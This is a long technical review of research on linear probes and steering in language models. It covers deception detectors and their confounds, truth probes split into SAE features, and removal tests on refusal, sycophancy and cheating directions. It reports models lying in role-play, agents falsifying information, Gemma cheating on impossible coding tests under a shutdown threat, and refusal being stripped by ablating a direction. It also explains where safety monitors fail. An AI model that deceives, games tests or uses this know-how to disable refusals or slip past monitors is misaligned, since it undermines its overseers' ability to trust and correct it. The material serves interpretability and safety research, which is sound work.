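Coloring tokens by their probe scores can rule out part of this explanation when the text is the same in both conditions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for Llama 3.1 8B and colored the tokens of one such pair. Both replies were the same unfinished factual statement. Only the system prompt differed, describing the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The same tokens received different scores, so the difference must have come from the system prompt.

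This doesn't mean that the model intended to deceive anyone, because the system prompt contains the word "deceptive" and attention could have carried that information to the later tokens. The colored words state a fact that is true, though incomplete, so they aren't a lie either.

Bajwa and Poesio also tested the probe on complete replies. In one dataset, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples again share the same reply, and the system prompt determines whether it is a lie. For example, a salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the prompt says whether this is true. The probe's AUROC on this dataset was 0.97. But the deceptive prompt in this example also promises a reward for making the sale, so the probe could have detected the incentive rather than the lie.

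In another dataset, Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the reply is either honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was only 0.71. At a threshold with 1 percent false alarms, it caught about 8 percent of the deceptive replies. The original probe scored 0.96 on Roleplaying in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible reason for the gap. Another possible reason is that the probe's training pairs vary only the context, as AI Liar does.

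They then used deception directions for steering and measured the effect in two ways. One was to ask the model whether an honest transcript was deceptive, while steering only the activations for that transcript. With V as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

(V for steered honest transcripts − V for honest transcripts) / (V for deceptive transcripts − V for honest transcripts)

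so 1 means that steering made honest transcripts look as deceptive to the model as the deceptive ones. The other was to let the steered model write its own replies and have another language model rate how deceptive they were, from 1 to 10.

On Roleplaying, the strongest steering along the difference between average activations had an effect of 0.35 on the model's verdict, compared with only 0.04 for the probe's own direction at the same strength. But the average rating of the model's replies was 6.71 both with and without steering along the first direction. So a direction can change how a model judges deception without making the model more deceptive, though each rating averages only 24 replies and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on behavior.

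### What the training examples leave undecided

The wording of the training instructions largely determines how well these probes work. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7 percent and the facts for 2.5 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent.

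On one set of questions that pressure a model to contradict known facts, the default instructions produced a probe with an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC was 0.689 with the default instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative and 0.797 with the best alternative for each dataset. The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked those probes by their results on the same datasets.

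Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, and that developers should match a probe to the kind of deception they fear. But the results would look much the same if each probe had mainly learned to recognize the situation its instructions described.

A probe can also fail because its training text was too uniform in style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but they collapsed when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles the probes hadn't encountered. The activations had therefore contained usable information, but the original training data hadn't required the probes to separate it from style.

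Other experiments identified some of what the probes had learned instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas that reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, a rebuilt version of the Apollo probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862 when all the true answers followed the assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a persona prompt. The AUROC fell to 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the persona prompt.

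Another test used questions whose correct answer breaks an instruction that the wrong answer follows. For example, one question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The rebuilt probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. Most of the other probes made the same mistake.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers were given under the persona prompt, and 1.000 on the obedience test. They designed the training data to break the link with obedience, so the persona result is more informative. Some confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other confounders, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers were given under the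 persona prompt.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a simple argument for why more examples of the same kind can't solve this problem. In a game, a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

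With allies, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same. A truth probe and a required-answer probe fitted only to conversations with allies would therefore have the same labels and the same weights. With rivals the labels are opposite, so for this one probe

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. However, the prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

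The direction trained on both kinds of conversation was the better detector, but the better detector again had less effect when used for steering. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu varied the steering strength and measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1. This rate ranged from 37 to 52 percent with the direction trained on both kinds of conversation, and from 16 to 93 percent with the direction trained on allies. Neither result proves that the model uses a representation of the truth, since steering could just make the model more likely to answer "1".

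### Ranking the parts of a truth probe

Better training data can make a probe more accurate, but it can't establish which parts of the probe's direction the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by splitting a truth probe into SAE features. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and had it reply "True" or "False". The probe was a truth direction w at layer 20, built with the method of Bürger and colleagues (2024). It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model had been told to lie.

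The SAE has 16,384 features, each with an activation f_i and a direction d_i, so the probe's score splits into one term per feature, apart from a constant:

w·h ≈ sum over features i of f_i·c_i, where c_i = w·d_i

The alignment c_i is how much the score changes when feature i becomes one unit more active. The researchers ranked the features by the size of c_i. They made a separate ranking from the model's output, using

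M = (the model's raw score for "True") − (its raw score for "False")

A_i = average of |∂M/∂f_i| over the statements

The model answers "True" when M is above 0, so A_i measures how sensitive its answer is to a small change in feature i.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would produce about 0.02 and 2.4 matches, so the rankings are related, but weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.10 over all features.

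To find which features affected the answer, the researchers subtracted f_i·d_i from the activations for each feature in a chosen set and counted how many answers flipped between "True" and "False". They also projected out the whole truth direction. One set combined both rankings. The two top-16 lists have only two features in common, so the researchers had to go much further down both rankings to find 16 shared features.

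| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 | 1.00 (by construction) |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 to 6.8 | 0.16 |
| 16 features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4 | 0.06 |
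| 16 random features | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.002 |

The first row is evidence for claim 4, because removing what the probe reads flipped nearly one in five answers. The model still produced a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a side effect of garbled output. But the features with the largest probe weights were a poor guide to which parts of the activations affected the answer.

One reason is that alignment doesn't depend on how active a feature is. Suppose feature A has an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1, while feature B has an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5. A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the score and B contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. Ranking by alignment puts A first, although B contributes about eleven times as much.

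Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account when choosing the set in the second row. They gave each feature a weight a_i between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to make the sum of a_i·f_i·c_i match the probe's score, with a penalty that kept the total weight small. They then selected the 16 features with the largest weights, only three of which were among the 16 most aligned. Removing the 16 selected features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

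Given this result, the paper's title sounds more pessimistic than its evidence. The selection used only the probe and the activations, with no information about what affects the output, yet the set it produced was the best of the five at changing the answer. Here, a good explanation of the score was also a good guide to the behavior, while reading the probe's weights without the activations failed.

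However, inactive features can't be the whole explanation. Removing the 16 most aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the 16 features high in both rankings, so at least some of the most aligned features were strongly active. Removing them changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the other 16, but flipped about half as many answers.

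Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features high in both rankings work well because they are active and aligned. But neither ranking measures how active a feature is, and the sensitivity ranking correlated only 0.07 with average activation.

They also say that these features recover two-thirds of the whole direction's effect, since 12.1 is two-thirds of 18.1. That comparison assumes both removals work the same way. But subtracting a feature deletes its entire vector, including the part perpendicular to the truth direction, which doesn't affect the probe's score. Removing these 16 features changed the probe's score by only 5 percent, so much of their effect on the answers probably came from that perpendicular part.

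The comparison with random features is a weaker test than it looks. Few SAE features are active at any one token, so removing 16 chosen at random, without matching how often they fire, often removes almost nothing.

The gap also narrowed on new statements. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing 28 features high in both rankings flipped 12.2 percent of answers, while removing 28 that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5 percent. The figures in the abstract, up to 27 percent compared with 6 percent, come from a set of 54 features tested on the same data used to rank them.

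### More answers of "False", but no more honesty

In a run with 800 statements, the model was instructed to deceive, and removing 16 features high in both rankings mostly made it follow that instruction more often. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from correct to wrong and about 16 went from wrong to correct.

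Tiwari and colleagues take the one-sided flips as a sign that these features control the output. But part of the imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have gone toward "False", slightly fewer than the actual 86.

The model's tendency to answer "True" also makes this a weak test of lying. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have answered every statement incorrectly, but this one answered 40 percent correctly, mostly by saying "True" to true statements. The experiment is evidence that the truth direction affects the choice between two words, but not that it controls a decision to deceive.

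### When a probe can't be split into features

The method failed on a second probe, which detects a form of cheating in code that Qwen3-8B reads. The cheating code contains the expected answers to the visible tests instead of solving the problem. An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, so the full formula for a probe's score includes an error term:

w·h = constant + sum over features i of f_i·c_i + w·error

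For this probe, the features accounted for only 26 percent of the score's margin and the SAE's reconstruction error for the other 74 percent. Removing the 50 features that best explained the score changed 32.7 percent of the probe's verdicts when the probe was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1 percent when it was applied to the real activations. A list of those features could have been mistaken for an explanation of the detector, even though it left out most of what determines the score. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking how much of the score the SAE preserves before interpreting any features. This check matters even if nobody names the features, so it is separate from the doubts about feature names raised by partly random SAEs.

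Even with a good SAE, there may be no single set of features that a probe relies on. The researchers also fitted logistic regression probes to the truth data with different amounts of regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Every probe was at least 98 percent accurate on its training data, but only about four of the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty. An engineer who listed a probe's top features could therefore get a different explanation by changing a setting that hardly affects its accuracy. For this reason, the researchers left these probes out of the main experiment.

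### Whether a monitor needs more than correlation

Developers who use a probe only as a monitor may consider most of this irrelevant, because a monitor, like the gate that stops hallucinated answers, would work even if the model didn't use what the probe reads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that correlated activations may sometimes be good enough if the correlation also holds where people use the probe. It also warns that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find accidental correlations.

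This is a good argument for many safety filters. If a probe looks for requests for help building weapons, people can read a sample of flagged and unflagged requests and count its mistakes. A forum post, *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, agrees that probes are valuable for such tasks but argues that deception is different. According to the post, developers who skip the work of understanding the model face extra work later, when they validate the probe. They need test cases that resemble real use and have reliable labels, and people often can't tell from the text alone whether a model was being deceptive.

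Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that researchers currently have reliably labeled examples of deception. Many tests put a model in a fictional scenario that rewards lying. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. If the model is playing a part, it may be no more trying to fool anyone than an actor speaking false lines is, so the label "deceptive" may be wrong. The insider-trading test that helped establish the Apollo probe has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and lies to a fictional boss.

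A prompt may even change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen under most kinds of questioning. They think its belief may have changed, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This avoids part of the difficulty because researchers can check it without deciding what the model intends. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request counts as lying. The team accepts this because the user receives the same false claim either way, but a monitor that passed their test would flag some harmless role-play by design.

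Without examples of real deception, developers may have to validate a probe on honest behavior, and Jayabahu found a case where this could not have shown which of two probes was better. The probes, trained for Llama 3.1 8B with different system prompts, were both 100 percent accurate on conversations with allies under one of these prompts. On conversations with rivals under the same prompt, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

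A probe can also seem in a test to predict what the model will do next (claim 3) when it mostly recognizes the situation. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features from a Llama model identified a prompt's topic area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behavior reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome. If bad behavior is concentrated in one topic area of the test data, a probe that recognizes that area will seem to predict the behavior until the mix of topics changes.

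Even a correlation that holds up may be too weak for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsified information and found an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8 percent of the runs with falsification, but at 1 percent it detected only 18.9 percent. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash on text that Gemini had written, so these results aren't evidence about Gemini's own activations.

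Knowing more about a probe's parts can help developers choose correlations that hold on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They split the activations into 100 principal components. As with the SAE features, the size of a component's weight was a poor guide to how well it would generalize. A probe limited to the components with the largest weights did no better on the new data than an ordinary probe.

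Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each component from example texts and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. Limiting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised the AUROC on reports about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, but on deliberate underperformance it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. They didn't test whether the model uses these components, so their method improves the correlation without establishing a cause.

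*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model's internal features predict whether its answers will be correct on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On data unlike the training data, features that play a causal role in producing the answer predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. Correctness is much easier to label than deception, so it is uncertain whether a deception monitor would benefit as much.

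## Refusal, flattery and cheating: removing what the detector reads

Projecting out a truth probe's direction flipped nearly a fifth of Gemma's answers. Researchers have run the same removal test on directions used to detect refusal, flattery and cheating. The behavior mostly disappeared in some models, didn't measurably change in others, and became slightly more common in one. These results are hard to interpret without knowing what a projection deletes and what it leaves.

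### What a projection deletes

For a direction d of length 1, the projection simplifies to

h − (h·d)d

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (10, 5). The detector's score is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) from h leaves (4, −3), which scores 0. Removing the same component from every token makes them all score 0, so this detector is useless. But the second coordinate has changed from 5 to −3, so a later layer that reads only that coordinate receives a very different input. What remains still varies from token to token, so a new detector might recover what the old one read.

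To prevent such recovery, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the projection. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on the result, until the newest one did barely better than guessing the most common label. They did this to the activations from which BERT predicts words, and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent.

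| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | BERT's accuracy afterward (%) | Same, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part of speech hurt its predictions much more. The last row is weak evidence, because removing 738 random directions also destroys most of BERT's ability to predict words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change.

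Removing random directions controls for general damage, but not for the loss of other information that accompanies the property. To test for that loss, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back after removing each property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent, so removing grammatical relations had probably deleted other information as well. Few later removal tests include this control.

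### The refusal direction

The best-known removal result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They repeated this at every layer and at each token between the instruction and the reply, then chose one of the resulting directions for each model. Removing that direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

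They added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer and every token, because if a direction is removed at only one layer, the next layer can write it back. For the same reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model to test whether it was necessary for a behavior the paper calls derailing. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but not the behavior. However, removing a direction at every layer may also remove something unrelated that it carries in another layer.

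Arditi and colleagues chose each direction partly because removing it suppressed refusal in a validation set. Their result shows that each model has such a direction, but not that removing a direction chosen for detection would suppress refusal as effectively. Most trigger scores come from directions chosen for detection.

Later studies found more than one direction related to refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses. A harmfulness score may therefore classify the request correctly (claim 2) but wrongly predict the reply (claim 3).

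Different refusal directions may work through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors obtained in three ways. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried one vector's effect through the model also carried most of the others' effects. A random set of connections twice as large carried less than 10 percent. Even at a cosine of 0.42, projecting out one direction removes only 18 percent of the other's squared length (0.42² ≈ 0.18). A test that removes one direction can therefore leave most of another in place, along with the mechanism they share.

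*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that none of three candidate refusal directions passed a removal test in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed 4 percent of refusals, and removing the one computed at the end of the model's reasoning reversed none. Removing the third, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated refusal in 88 percent of cases, but only because the model wrote incoherent text. Without a check for coherence, this result would have looked like strong evidence that refusal depends on that direction.

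### Information that survives removal

When removal has no effect, the model may have used another copy of the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested for such copies by training a new probe after each removal. Most of the experiments used four-layer models trained on exact tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before removal and 0.988 after, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

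Jiang explains this with a model that stores a fact y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing what it reads leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The behavior collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. Since y is still present in both cases, Jiang concludes that neither result shows whether the model needed it.

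For a trigger score, the collapse is more informative than this suggests, because Claim 4 is about the component that the detector reads. If removing that component did no unrelated damage, the collapse is evidence that the model relied on it.

Jiang then removed direction after direction, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and found that the models did depend on the information. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the full set eliminated 78 to 98 percent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 4 percent for random sets of the same size.

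However, the full sets typically contained more than half of the 128 available directions, so this result is weak evidence about any one of them. Even repeated removal can be incomplete. In one training run, a new probe did hardly better than guessing after 23 removals, yet the model still solved the task, possibly because the information remained in a form that no linear probe can detect.

The effect of removing a probe's direction also depends on the layer. In a 24-layer model trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, where it reached 99.0 percent. Removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. Developers who pick the layer where detection is best may therefore get a score based on a direction the model hardly uses.

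### A removal test for safety probes

A 2026 forum post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, proposes removal as a standard test for safety detectors, because developers usually check only detection and addition. It compares two ways of finding a direction for refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One takes the difference between average activations, and the other fits a classifier. According to the post, adding or subtracting each direction changed the behavior, with larger amounts having more effect. Removal was less reliable:

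| Model and behavior | Removal, difference between averages | Removal, fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | worked | worked |
| Gemma 2, refusal | failed (refusals rose 3 points) | worked |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | worked | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | failed | failed at three of four checkpoints |

The post reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every detector, but its table gives 0.49 for the difference between averages in Mistral. That direction did no better than chance at detection, so its failure in the removal test isn't evidence of a gap between detection and control. The Gemma result is more relevant, if the stated AUROC holds there.

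The post attributes the Gemma result to a difference between averages that mixes the cause of the behavior with something else that varies within each group, such as the formality of the prompts. In the topic and intent example, projecting out such a mixed direction raised intent from 1 to 1.8 on one input. Something similar may have raised refusals in Gemma, although the post gives no margin of error for the 3-point increase.

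The correction finds the direction along which activations vary most within the groups, removes it and recomputes the difference between the groups' averages. If topic varied widely within both groups in the example, the correction would remove topic and leave a direction that reflects only intent. In Gemma, removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The correction can discard useful signal if the behavior varies a lot within the groups, and the post reports some loss of this kind for refusal in Llama 3.

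The post replaces the original direction with the corrected one only when the cosine between them is below 0.80. In the example the cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the corrected direction would replace the original. In Gemma it was 0.54. The author chose the 0.80 cutoff after seeing the same 22 test cases used to evaluate it. No case had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cutoff in that gap would have given the same choices, but a new model's cosine could easily fall inside it.

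The procedure found a working direction in 17 of the 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five. Its last step is the removal test itself, so these results don't show that it predicts accurately. The cosine is used only to choose which of two directions to test, and a developer could test both instead.

### Giving in when a user objects

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ran a more careful removal test on one form of sycophancy, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. They asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for instance by doubting them or citing an expert. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations when it kept its correct answer from its average when it switched to a wrong one. Comparing cases within a question keeps the resulting direction from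 merely separating easy questions from hard ones.

They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the calculation. Only the three largest models reached it, although all but the smallest beat a threshold based on randomly shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

| Model | AUROC | Wrong switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
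|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the wrong switches and didn't make the model more evasive. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to giving in, though most of the wrong switches still happened.

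Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether removal will work. Three models are too few to establish that, and the smallest provides little evidence because its interval includes −4.8, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama result does rule out an effect that large, but 13 percent of Llama's replies in that experiment got stuck in repetition, with or without the removal. Aamir and Bin Adil also planned to test a fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, but postponed the test to limit costs. They expect removal to have no effect in that model.

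The direction may also partly represent the type of objection. Each model saw only one wording of each type for a given question, so a switch and a non-switch on the same question always followed different types of objection. If models give in more often to plain doubt than to a user's disappointment, a probe that recognizes plain doubt would predict switches better than chance.

### Cheating on an impossible test

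In another 2026 experiment, posted on a forum, an independent researcher studied cheating in Gemma 2 2B. The forum rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so its results need extra caution. The model was not specially trained to cheat. The researcher told it in a prompt that it was on its last attempt at an impossible coding test and would be shut down if it failed. The prompt also offered a forbidden way around the test, such as setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified.

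A probe used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would cheat. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the training and test examples came from the same 17 conditions, which combined different prompts and steering settings. When the researcher tested it on a condition left out of training, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. The probe had apparently learned to recognize the conditions, which differed greatly in how often the model cheated.

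The model cheated in 4 percent of replies in one condition and 56 percent in another. With the same number of replies from each condition, a detector that recognized only the condition would have an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting cheating.

The researcher also trained probes on the replies themselves and subtracted their directions at layer 20 while the model wrote. Two language models judged which replies cheated. These are the results for the probe trained to detect cheating:

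| Condition | Cheating, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cheating, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| False variable | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| False variable, with steering toward calm and confidence | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Copied answers, with the same steering | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

Suppressing the signal did not consistently reduce cheating. But each figure comes from only 30 to 50 replies, so a single comparison could miss a change of 20 points. The judges also disagreed by 47 points about how often the model cheated in the first condition before the suppression. The researcher intervened at only one layer, so later layers may have rebuilt the signal. The probe was trained on replies that already did or did not contain cheating, so it may have recognized the description of a cheat after the model had decided on it.

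Adding a different direction had a large effect. The researcher computed it from pairs of stories about AI agents acting with and without authorization. In one scenario the model cheated in 65 percent of replies without steering, 20 percent with steering against this direction and 72 percent with steering along it. Cheating changed as expected in most other scenarios, but not in one where the model had to insert a false record into a database.

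The post concludes that adding a direction works and suppressing a probe's direction doesn't. The comparison can't show that the type of intervention made the difference, because the two directions also came from different data and were applied at different layers. The researcher didn't project out the authorization direction or steer toward cheating with the cheating probe. A fair comparison would apply both interventions to both directions at the same layers.

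### Two probes with the same fit

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) kept more of these factors constant. Two probes read the same SAE at the same layer of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. One detected eagerness to use tools such as web search, and the other willingness to take risks. They had almost the same R² (the share of the variation in the labels that a probe accounts for), at 0.792 and 0.795. Their directions were nearly perpendicular.

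Yap added each direction while the model worked through 50 tasks as an agent. At the highest strength tested, the tool-use direction raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, mostly web searches. The risk direction made the model ask the user for help less often but apparently didn't make it do much else instead. Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert" and concludes that a good fit doesn't show that a direction influences behavior.

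The conclusion is sound, but "inert" is too strong. At the same steering strength, the risk direction reduced reliance on the user by 1.29 standard deviations, about twice as much as the tool-use direction (0.68). At the setting Yap reports as best, the model used no tools in 70 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent without steering, so the direction may have disrupted the model's work in general. The labels also came from prompts written to encourage or discourage each trait, so a probe could fit them well by recognizing the prompts.

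This test only added the directions, so it doesn't show whether the model needs either one. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a similar failure in Gemma 3 4B. One direction distinguished final losses and gains from ones still open, even on new prompts, but adding it didn't reliably change how much the model wagered.

Yap's results also depended on timing. Adding a direction for acting independently at every token greatly increased tool use. Adding it only while the model read the prompt increased tool use somewhat less, and adding it only while the model wrote had no detectable effect. Yap infers that the model decides whether to act or ask before it starts writing. If that holds for other behaviors, a gate that fires during the reply could intervene too late even if its score is accurate. The experiment tested one direction at two strengths, in a model that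 processes much of its input differently from an ordinary transformer.

### Probes limited to directions that affect the output

A probe can also take the model's use of its activations into account from the start. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly small changes along different directions affect the next-token probabilities. For a small step, they split the change in the probability of words that express a concept into three factors:

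change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much the step changes the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words already have a moderate probability. Alignment measures whether the step raises the scores of those words more than the scores of other words.

Suppose the words for refusing have a total probability of 0.1, and one unit of steering raises their raw scores by 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. Capacity and responsiveness are then both √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and alignment is 1. The probability of refusing initially rises at a rate equal to their product, 0.09 per unit. If the words start at a probability of 0.001, the rate is only about 0.001 per unit. The same direction can therefore seem to control a behavior in one context and have almost no effect in another.

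Shafran and Geva averaged these sensitivities over many texts and found the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. They then trained linear probes that could use only combinations of those directions. Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, median detection accuracy was 90.4 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for ordinary probes. The restricted probes were better for steering. On a score that combines expression of the concept with fluency, their median gain over ordinary probes was 118 percent in Gemma, 57 percent in Qwen, 23 percent in Mistral and 17 percent in Llama.

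Some of what makes an ordinary probe accurate therefore helps little with control, and developers can remove it with little loss. But the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference between average activations, which needs no such calculation. Their advantage is that one direction can both detect and steer a behavior fairly well.

Shafran and Geva tested adding these directions but not removing them, so it remains open whether the models need them. They found that the most effective direction for a concept changes with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in the later layers, where they were most alike. A trigger score uses the same direction for every text, so a direction shown to control a behavior in one set of prompts may not control it in another.
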